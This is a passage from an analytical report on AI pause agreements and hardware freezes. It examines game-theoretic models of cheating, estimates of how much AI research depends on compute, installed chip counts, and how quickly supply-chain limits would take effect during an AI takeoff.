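A hardware freeze would keep the catch-up time from shrinking during the pause. If neither country added chips, a secret program that began in the third year would have no more compute than one that began on the first day. Gan didn't run that case, but halving the growth of the weaker country's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time to 13.3 months, and with no growth it would be longer. The opposite change supports this reading, since cooperation would end in month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of every six.

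The length of takeoff hardly affects the last date for cooperation in Gan's model. In an appendix, Gan repeats the exercise with a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed, and the date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The change is small largely because Gan keeps the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time the same in both versions. A slower takeoff could well change them. For example, if a six-month lead covers less progress in a slower takeoff, a rival might erase it sooner.

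The 36-month version does change how much a pause helps. After a three-year pause by both countries, the probability of catastrophe is 10.3 percent in this version and 2.3 percent in the 18-month version. Most of the remaining risk comes from the weaker country, which learns less about safety. If the agreement also requires that country to match the leader's safety research, the risk falls to 1.5 percent, and cooperation lasts until about month 32. Gan calls 36 months a slow case. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the same period range from nine to 18 months, but the slowest tenth of its simulated takeoffs take at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster.

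The month 18.9 result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control behind the payoffs. The payoffs also use a 40 percent risk of catastrophe from a race, but that risk is 80 percent in the model's own simulations. At 80 percent, a leader who discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the threat to restart does not deter cheating. Cooperation then becomes possible only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and it ends in month 10.4. If a full-speed race carries a 25 percent risk, cooperation is possible for only a few days at the normal cost of inspections.

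Gan also treats a country as defeated once its rival passes the point where the country paused. In the simulation, a leader who did nothing for the full 36 months was overtaken but still finished takeoff first. If finishing first is what matters, a weaker rival gains much less by cheating. The low risks after a long pause also depend on the assumption that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

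The model may understate the strength of the weaker country, whose own research is equivalent to having 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which puts China at 11 percent. Gan gives a formula for a rival that learns nothing from the leader. At the start of the pause, such a rival with a ninth of the compute and a six-month lag would need 10.9 months to catch up, and cooperation would end around month 10. If the rival copied from the leader, cooperation would end sooner.

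### Plan A and the chips it would accumulate

Plan A includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, much longer than 18.9 months, but its chips would accumulate more slowly by then. According to Forethought, the world's stock of compute would grow by 25% to 100% a year from 2034, whereas it quadruples each year in Gan's model. At the middle of that range, compute would take about three times as long to grow by the same factor, so 18.9 months becomes roughly 57, just short of five years. However, Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, since China would nearly catch up in chips and all algorithms would be public. Gan finds that when the two sides are equal and inspections have their normal cost, cooperation can't begin unless a cheater needs a lead of at least seven months to win.

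Forethought worries that Plan A could collapse and estimates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if it did. In its scenario, governments would hold back new algorithms from about 2030 while compute grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If every tenfold increase in compute made an intelligence explosion five times as fast, it would run 25 times as fast after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times as fast after one in 2040. At the 2040 speed, an explosion that would have taken a year could take a day. Gan's square-root relationship gives a smaller speedup of a hundredfold by 2040, which would shorten a year to less than four days.

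To address this problem, Plan A proposes placing American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could quickly destroy the other's if the other cheated. Forethought doubts that either would do it. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works if both sides refrain from striking, this arrangement requires the country that discovers cheating to be willing to strike at once. To keep the cheater from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy.

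How serious this is depends on how takeoff would have gone without Plan A. If a fast takeoff was already almost certain to end in disaster, a faster one can hardly make things worse. But Forethought argues that if a shortage of compute would have kept takeoff slow and the risk of disaster was only 10 percent, the accumulated chips could create a fast takeoff that would not otherwise have happened. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has more reason to insist that an agreement limit chips as well as research.

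*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a similar warning, but its numbers are partly arbitrary. For example, the remaining improvements in the model get used up about a hundred times faster once takeoff starts. Nearly all of the jump in peak speed described earlier comes from the assumption that a larger training cluster can run more copies of the AI as researchers. Without this effect, heavier spending before takeoff raises the peak only from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year.

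The author also raised spending in Davidson's model, and takeoff again became faster. In several models, then, a pause that lets chips accumulate makes the following takeoff faster. These results aren't independent evidence, though, because all the models assume that more compute speeds up research, and that it continues to do so even after the supply of chips has grown a hundredfold. If a shortage of something else, such as good ideas or time to run long experiments, soon limited research, the accumulated chips would be less dangerous, and a freeze on new ones would delay a slow takeoff by much less than the table suggests.

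## Estimates of how much AI research depends on compute

In the simulation models, the delay from a hardware freeze depended heavily on an assumed link between compute and research speed, often a square root. Several economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate that link from company spending, published papers and the history of algorithms. Their results range from a freeze hardly slowing AI researchers, because they could make up for the missing chips, to a freeze holding back algorithms almost as much as it holds back chips.

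### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a day. It then develops AI systems that do the work of 9,000 more researchers, but it gets no more chips. If every idea needs a full-sized experiment, the AI systems mostly wait for chips and research goes no faster. Research speeds up a lot if they can choose better experiments, run smaller ones or stop failing ones early.

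The elasticity of substitution measures how far a company switches from one input to another when their relative price changes. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 uses four times as much compute per researcher as before. With an elasticity of 0.5 it uses 41 percent more, and with an elasticity of zero it doesn't change the mix. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one.

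A standard formula turns the elasticity, σ, into a speed of research:

speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how many times faster research would go with more researchers but the same amount of compute as now. The equal weights on compute and labor are an assumption.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
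|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No limit |

An elasticity of one gives the square root in Gan's model. A lower elasticity limits the speed of research, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they become. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, no amount of AI labor could make algorithms improve more than about six times as fast without more compute. Progress would then slow from that peak, because ideas get harder to find.

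### What four AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research itself. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated staff numbers, the average wage, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. They then checked how compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages.

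The first version of the calculation measures compute as a number of operations and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between compute and employees. Companies responded to cheap compute by using far more of it per employee, as they would if one could easily replace the other. On this estimate, a company with plenty of AI researchers could do without much of the extra compute that it would lose under a freeze.

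The second version counts experiments near the scale of the company's largest models. If the next model needs ten times as much compute, an informative test for it may also need ten times as much. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

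Both results rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute from only one company in one year, based on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This especially weakens the second version, because a constant ratio fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with wages and compute prices.

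The first version's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. The elasticity falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar to the main ones, but an elasticity below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

A commenter on the study objected that a software intelligence explosion is possible even if labor and compute are complements. When a company doubles the efficiency of its software, it can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs double without any new chips. But this wouldn't help if experiments have to match the scale of the largest models. A better algorithm makes those models more capable too, so each useful experiment still takes the same share of the company's chips.

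### The case that the shortage comes late

Forethought thinks Epoch AI's ceiling of about six is far too low. Its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that economists usually estimate these elasticities from situations where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure what happens when a factory gets more workers, not when its workers think faster or have much better ideas.

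In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, that change alone would reach the sixfold limit, and it would be odd if millions of superhuman researchers could add nothing more.

A commenter in a related discussion raised a different problem with the ceiling, using the example of a single slow-thinking researcher named Bob who has all of today's AI chips to himself. Applied to Bob's world, the same formula would imply that no research staff could ever work more than about six times as fast as Bob, which is plainly false. The ceiling depends on the mix of chips and people at the starting point, and nobody knows whether today's companies are shorter of chips or of talent.

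Forethought also argues that experiments need not grow with the largest models. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. In its view, algorithmic progress would have slowed if such experiments were essential. Researchers can often extrapolate from small tests, and some improvements, such as better data or tools around a finished model, may need few large tests.

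Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and one. It considers the difference between those values small early in an intelligence explosion and large later on. In the table, a company with 1,000 times as much research labor would work ten times as fast at the lower value and 32 times as fast at the higher one. Even a tenfold speedup would be enough for a fast takeoff, if research stayed that fast as ideas got harder to find.

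Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining one as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. That is nearly as large as the total gain in the earlier example's five-year takeoff. A hardware freeze that began when AI took over research would probably do little in such a case. The estimate is an informed guess, based largely on conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited talent could achieve.

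### Whether AI research can pay for itself

Even if AI researchers never run short of experiments, each improvement takes more work than the last because the easiest ones come first. Researchers measure the return to research effort with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose AI has fully automated AI research, and r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, is 1.5. Doubling research effort then makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, who can produce the next doubling of efficiency sooner than the last. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. Without new chips, progress accelerates if r stays above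 one and slows if r is below one.

The model behind r has two parts. A parameter λ describes how much faster discoveries come when the research staff grows, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of AI researchers rises in step with efficiency:

growth rate of efficiency ∝ efficiency^(λ − β), and r = λ / β

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields by comparing the growth in published papers with the improvement in algorithms. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) both extend well below one.

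These numbers would allow a very fast takeoff. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assumed that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 24 percent less time than the one before, so after about 17 months progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data.

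Accounting for a fixed supply of compute for experiments can reverse the result. Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's 2024 budget that about two thirds of research spending went to compute and one third to staff. If the elasticity is one, AI researchers can increase only the labor share, so the effective value of r falls to a third of its previous value. This puts all of their estimates below one.

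Suppose a freeze stops chip growth when algorithms are improving threefold a year. At that rate they would improve 243-fold in five years. With the averages Chan and colleagues used and the adjustment for fixed compute, the same equation gives only about a 13-fold improvement. If extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, it gives about sixfold. The earlier delay table assumed that a freeze might halve the rate of algorithmic progress, which would mean about a 16-fold improvement over five years. That assumption now looks reasonable for a long freeze, but it would greatly overstate the slowdown if experiments that needed less compute, or clever extrapolation, kept r above one.

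The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. An alternative calculation based on OpenAI's staff and compute gives an r of about 0.96 before any adjustment for fixed compute, but it leaves out academic research. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may be too high because the number of chips was growing throughout the period, and some apparent software progress may have depended on them. The estimates may also be too low, because most ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

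Ho and Whitfill think better experiments would help more than further analysis of the same data. For example, a company could randomly give its researchers different compute budgets and see how much less those with small budgets discovered. Testing whether the discoveries still worked at the largest scale would be harder, since only a few companies can afford a training run that size.

### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

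In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how much AI would have to speed up research for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or training compute. They found that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From companies' reports about their engineers, they estimated that each point had raised productivity by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and that this gain was increasing.

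If those numbers are right, a freeze imposed now would still slow AI progress, because the feedback loop couldn't make up for the missing chips. Once the gain passed 15 percent, progress could accelerate on installed chips alone. A government that waited for clear signs of an explosion before imposing a freeze could therefore lose most of the benefit.

The margin between 9 and 15 percent is much less certain than it sounds. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems and employs two of the paper's authors, described the calibration in a note as "very loose" and a first draft. It found no overwhelming evidence that a shortage of compute, data or anything else would stop an acceleration, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid one. The gain could also have grown since. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was doing 26 percent of its research and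 development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that r combines. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks that only humans can do will hold up the research. It also has to get more work out of each chip, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

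Tadepalli estimated the return for efficiency at 1.07, barely above the break-even value of one, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability was 3.45. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli cautions that the 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations leave out experimental compute, and including it would presumably lower the share.

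The central estimate of the return for efficiency is so close to the threshold that lowering it by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in Tadepalli's model. A hardware freeze could plausibly lower it that much, because each AI researcher would be able to run fewer experiments. At the top of the range, however, the return would have to fall by 60 percent.

### What past discoveries needed

Another way to judge a freeze is to look at how much compute researchers used for earlier discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cataloged 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models. About half would have been possible with at most eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-center chip, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The inventors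 of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips.

A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Some were more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic, so testing them didn't require training a whole model. A few of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, for example, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

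These caps are thousands of times stricter than a freeze that leaves a leading company with hundreds of thousands of chips. If half of past discoveries could have been made even under an eight-chip cap, a freeze at the present level wouldn't have prevented many of them. Barnett's institute favors strict limits on hardware, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

The compute used to make new discoveries is growing, though. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations rose 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware rose 2.1-fold a year. If those trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. A company whose hardware was frozen at 500,000 H100s could run 500 such projects at once in 2028, but only about 100 typical projects in 2030. Around 2036, a single project would need the whole cluster. A freeze would therefore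 restrict research more in a takeoff lasting many years than in one lasting months.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute companies use to make a discovery. He counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, leaving out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests on larger models. He also couldn't include the leading companies' secret methods, and he left out improvements made after a model's initial training.

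The figures may overstate how much compute researchers need. People with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap, they could run smaller tests, let them run for longer and abandon bad ideas sooner. Researchers may be using more compute partly because more is available, in which case their use would level off under a freeze. The catalog also gives every innovation equal weight, so losing half of them could reduce progress by much more or much less than half.

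### Whether better algorithms need bigger models

An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations mattered most. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. The gains they measured, combined with estimates from other studies, came to less than 100-fold at small scale.

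They then trained models of different sizes, using both the transformer and the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes that help more as models grow: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

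If some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from the growth of training runs. Suppose a company invents nothing new but trains a larger transformer every year. Its models would appear to become more efficient each year compared with LSTMs of the same size, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. A hardware freeze would mostly stop that part of the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Such limits could also cause researchers to miss good ideas, since a method that helps only in large models may look unremarkable in a small test.

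This finding weakens Forethought's argument that algorithms kept improving even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. If growing training runs produced much of the measured improvement, progress in finding new methods could have been slower than it seemed. Improvements that worked equally well at every scale raised efficiency only about 2.6-fold over 11 years. At that rate, Tadepalli's calculation would give a return for efficiency of about 0.1, far too low for a software intelligence explosion.

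That figure underestimates progress under a compute freeze because it leaves out the chance of another discovery like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017 models. If governments had frozen compute that year, developers would still have got that gain and missed only the extra advantage that came with larger models.

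The study also extrapolates a long way. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while leading models in 2023 had many billions. A small error in estimating how the LSTM improves with size would change the result considerably. The study ends in 2023, before developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Nobody has done a similar comparison for the methods that now drive much of AI progress.

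### A forecast in which compute sets the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives some idea of how much a slower supply of chips would delay AI progress if research depended on compute alone. It uses OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of the company's compute slows from about 2028. The paper forecasts that AI would be able to complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the existing trend suggested. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because they are further in the future, so more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

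Those dates are already outdated. The forecast used a trend in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, but Chan and colleagues estimate that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. The forecast depends on a fixed ratio between compute and progress, which no longer holds unless the growth of compute sped up by as much.

The forecast also assumes that experimental compute is the only thing that limits research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Its lead author, Parker Whitfill, also coauthored the study of four companies, the estimates of r, and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, all of which leave that possibility open. The forecast's appendix includes a version in which researchers contribute to progress alongside compute. In that version, a freeze would slow the growth of AI capabilities but wouldn't stop it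 as long as the research staff kept growing, and a company can add AI researchers much faster than human ones.

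## Counts of installed chips and the time a limit takes to bite

The more chips AI researchers already have, the further they could get without new ones. Some AI chips do many times the work of others, so analysts count them in H100 equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts each chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

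### How many chips exist and who uses them

By the end of 2025, the largest chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents. If installation takes three months, roughly 16 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it takes six months, about 12 million were.

The stock tripled in 2025 and has grown a little more slowly since. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that compute grew 2.6-fold over the latest year measured. Extrapolating at that rate gives about 50 million H100 equivalents sold and 40 million running at the end of 2026. An older forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, was slightly lower. It projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million by the end of 2027, which implies about 44 million at the end of 2026.

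The capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the same year, faster than the number of H100 equivalents. Running an agent depends on a chip's memory and connections as well as its arithmetic, and newer chips have improved in all three. Halting production would therefore reduce the future number of AI agents by more than you would expect from the count of H100 equivalents.

Five leading AI developers were together using an estimated 38 percent or so of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab are especially uncertain because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips. Google as a whole owned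 about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its cloud business used about half of that. Much of the rest of the world's AI compute probably goes to recommending posts and advertisements, generating images and running smaller language models.

The chips are more concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

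OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. An older Epoch AI estimate put growth at only 2.2-fold a year, but it compared spending and so left out gains in compute per dollar. The newer figure supports Gan's assumption that a leading company's compute doubles every six months, at least for now. But a company can't outgrow the whole industry forever. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they have about 80 percent, and after that they can grow barely faster than chip production. A takeoff that lasted several years could run into this ceiling, but one that began in 2027 and lasted a few months would not.

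### What the present stock could do

If an H100 sustains half its peak speed, or about 10^15 operations per second, it matches the chip in the earlier example, where a training run of 10^27 operations took 116,000 chips and 100 days. The 40 million now running could in principle do about 345 such runs at once, or 34 runs ten times as large. If every chip in the world worked on a single run for a year, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^30 operations, slightly more than the highest training estimate from Byrnes's comparison with the brain, which was about 10^30.

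Nobody could assemble a run of that size, since the chips have many owners and sit in many buildings, and most are busy with other work. But a leading company wouldn't need to. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, the company now has about seven million H100 equivalents and could train a 10^28-operation model in 100 days on a sixth of them.

The world's running chips could support five million copies of a frontier model at eight chips per copy, the figure used in earlier examples. Each copy can usually handle several tasks at once, so the number of agents would be higher. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Running around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.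 The chips made in those three years will provide roughly three times the compute running now, so the chips running now might support 10 million to 50 million agents.

These totals cover the whole world, but a single company's share is already large. A company with seven million H100 equivalents could run nearly 90,000 AI researchers on a tenth of them. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. So if the AI of 2027 can do a human researcher's job, a halt to chip production today wouldn't cause a shortage of researchers. It could still limit how many experiments they could run, so the disputed estimates of how well researchers can replace experiments matter a great deal.

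### If production stopped today

The table compares three scenarios for the number of H100 equivalents sold, without subtracting chips that wear out. The middle row assumes that factories keep making about 10 million a quarter, roughly their current rate.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.6 times a year | 50 million | 130 million | 340 million | 880 million |
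| Production stays at its present rate | 50 million | 90 million | 130 million | 170 million |
| Production stops | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |

If chip production stopped for three years, the world would have about 6 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, which would severely constrain a takeoff that needed those years of growth. The halt would change almost nothing in its first three months, because about 10 million H100 equivalents are already waiting to be installed and would increase the installed total by a quarter. A three-month takeoff that began on the same day as the halt would be over before the halt had much effect.

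The largest AI companies could also keep growing for a while by taking chips from everyone else. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of its successor. If OpenAI now has about a sixth of the world's running compute, it could double its share and still leave two thirds to others. At its recent growth rate, that doubling would take six months. To keep up that rate for a full year, OpenAI would need more than half of the world's chips, which rivals and governments would presumably resist. A worldwide halt could therefore take six months or more to restrain the company closest to superintelligence, unless it came with limits on how much compute one company may rent.

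This slack will probably shrink as the leading companies take a larger share of the market. If they already had 80 percent of the world's chips when production stopped, they would have few chips left to rent. This is another reason a halt would work better late in a slow takeoff than at the start of a fast one.

A long halt would eventually reduce the stock, because chips wear out. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts between three and six years. About 60 percent of the compute sold so far was sold in 2026. If every chip lasted exactly three years, the world would lose 40 percent of its present stock by the end of 2028 and the rest by the end of 2029. With six-year lifetimes, those dates would be 2031 and 2032. Governments that wanted a ten-year freeze would therefore have to allow replacements and decide whether owners may replace a worn-out chip with a faster one.

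Owners would probably find ways to make chips last longer if they couldn't buy new ones. Meta has already said it will keep some older data centers running beyond their planned lifetimes because new servers are scarce. Past practice is also a poor guide to how long chips would remain useful for training the best models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model that developers trained on it. Developers switched because better chips had arrived, which wouldn't happen under a halt.

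### How long each kind of rule takes to work

How soon a limit reduces compute depends on where in the supply chain it applies. Limits on new chip factories take the longest. Epoch AI estimates that an advanced factory takes four to five years, including the time to get permits and to bring chip defects down to a low level. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives two to four years for construction, "and sometimes longer".

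Adding equipment to an existing factory is faster. ASML takes about 12 to 18 months to deliver its chip-printing machines, and installing and adjusting them brings the total to about two years. A data center for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build, although the first Colossus cluster took only 122 days. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Installation then takes up to three months, though some cloud companies have reduced it to weeks.

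Decisions about factories take years to affect the supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. The resulting shortage became the main limit on AI data centers only in 2026. TSMC has already sold its capacity for its most advanced chips through 2028. A government ban on new factories today would affect the supply of chips in the early 2030s.

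The next table applies these lags to Gan's equation for research speed. It assumes that the rule starts on the first day of takeoff, that compute would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, and that all growth stops when the lag ends.

| What the rule forbids | Time before it works | Delay to an 18-month takeoff | Delay to a 3-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering finished chips | About 3 months | 5.5 months | 35 months |
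| Placing new orders for chips | About 6 months | 3.4 months | 28 months |
| Starting new data centers | About 18 months | None | 8 months |
| Ordering new chipmaking machines | About 2 years | None | 3 months |
| Starting new chip factories | 4 to 5 years | None | None |

The delays in the last three rows are upper bounds. Under a ban on new machines, existing factories would keep making chips, so the world's stock would keep growing, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Under a ban on new data centers, manufacturers could store chips until somebody had a building and enough electricity for them. This would create an overhang, which a limit on deliveries avoids, although using the stored chips would still require months of construction.

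Governments can shorten some of these lags by stopping projects already under way. If they also blocked delivery of chipmaking machines that factories had already ordered, output would stop growing after about six to 12 months instead of two years. This would cost more because companies would lose money they had already spent. Governments can also shorten the wait during takeoff by acting before it begins. A ban on new data centers that started 18 months before takeoff would already be limiting computing capacity on the first day.

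The same lags slow the recovery when a limit ends. If governments banned new factories for five years, the first new factory would open four or five years after the ban ended. Lifting a ban on chip deliveries would let compute grow again within months. Restrictions on factories are therefore nearly useless against a fast takeoff that has already begun, but they carry the least risk of a sudden jump in compute after they end.

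AI could make all of these figures obsolete. Epoch AI notes that robots might speed up construction and AI systems might improve the designs, but it doesn't expect lead times to fall enough to keep compute growing at its recent pace. A slow takeoff would give AI more time to shorten lead times. If it did, a limit on factories would work sooner, because the factories it prevented would have opened sooner.

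### How fast takeoff appears to be going

Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, relies on ratings by the company's own models. It also measures how much of the work AI leads, not how fast the work goes. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and gain little speed if people had to check everything.

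Still, the change took only six months. If the ratio of AI-led to human-led work kept growing at the same rate, AI would lead about 90 percent of the work by February 2027. There is no strong reason to expect such steady growth, since companies probably handed over the easiest work first. But even if the ratio grew much more slowly, AI would lead most of the work before a ban on new data centers had any effect.

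General measures of capability are rising quickly too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, five points above the previous record. Bogaart and colleagues say this is above the recent trend but caution that it is one data point. Cunningham and colleagues very loosely estimated that each point raises the productivity of AI research by about 9 percent, in which case a five-point gain would raise it by about half.

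None of this shows how long takeoff will last. If it began in early 2027 and lasted 18 months, the upper end of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts, it would end in the second half of 2028. If governments banned new data centers and chip factories today, the ban wouldn't reduce the number of data centers until around the middle of 2028, or the number of factories until around 2031. Only a limit on chip deliveries, chip orders or the use of installed chips would have much effect before takeoff ended.

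If takeoff began on the same date but lasted five years, it would end in 2032, and a ban on new chipmaking machines would restrict more than half of it. Since nobody knows how long takeoff will last, a government that wants to be ready for both cases would have to prepare controls on installed chips as well as new ones.

### Old chips, new chips and the closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. New chips are easier to count than chips already sold, because they come from a few factories that depend on a few suppliers, and inspectors could record each chip before anyone buys it. Chips already sold may have changed hands, been smuggled abroad or gone to military sites where foreign inspectors are unwelcome.

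Most AI compute sits in relatively few large data centers, so the old chips are easier to find than one would expect from their number. But Barnett points out that the absolute number of missing chips matters as well as their share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is little more than 1 percent of the world's present stock, but it would be enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10^27 operations if someone could bring the chips together.

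If production continues, unrecorded chips become a smaller share of the total over time. If governments began recording every new chip today and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, recorded chips would make up about 85 percent of the world's compute within two years. Most of the unrecorded ones would wear out a few years later. A government could therefore start at the factories in a slow takeoff and let old chips become less important, whereas in a fast takeoff it would have to find them. Halting production would work against this approach, because every chip in the world would then be an old one.

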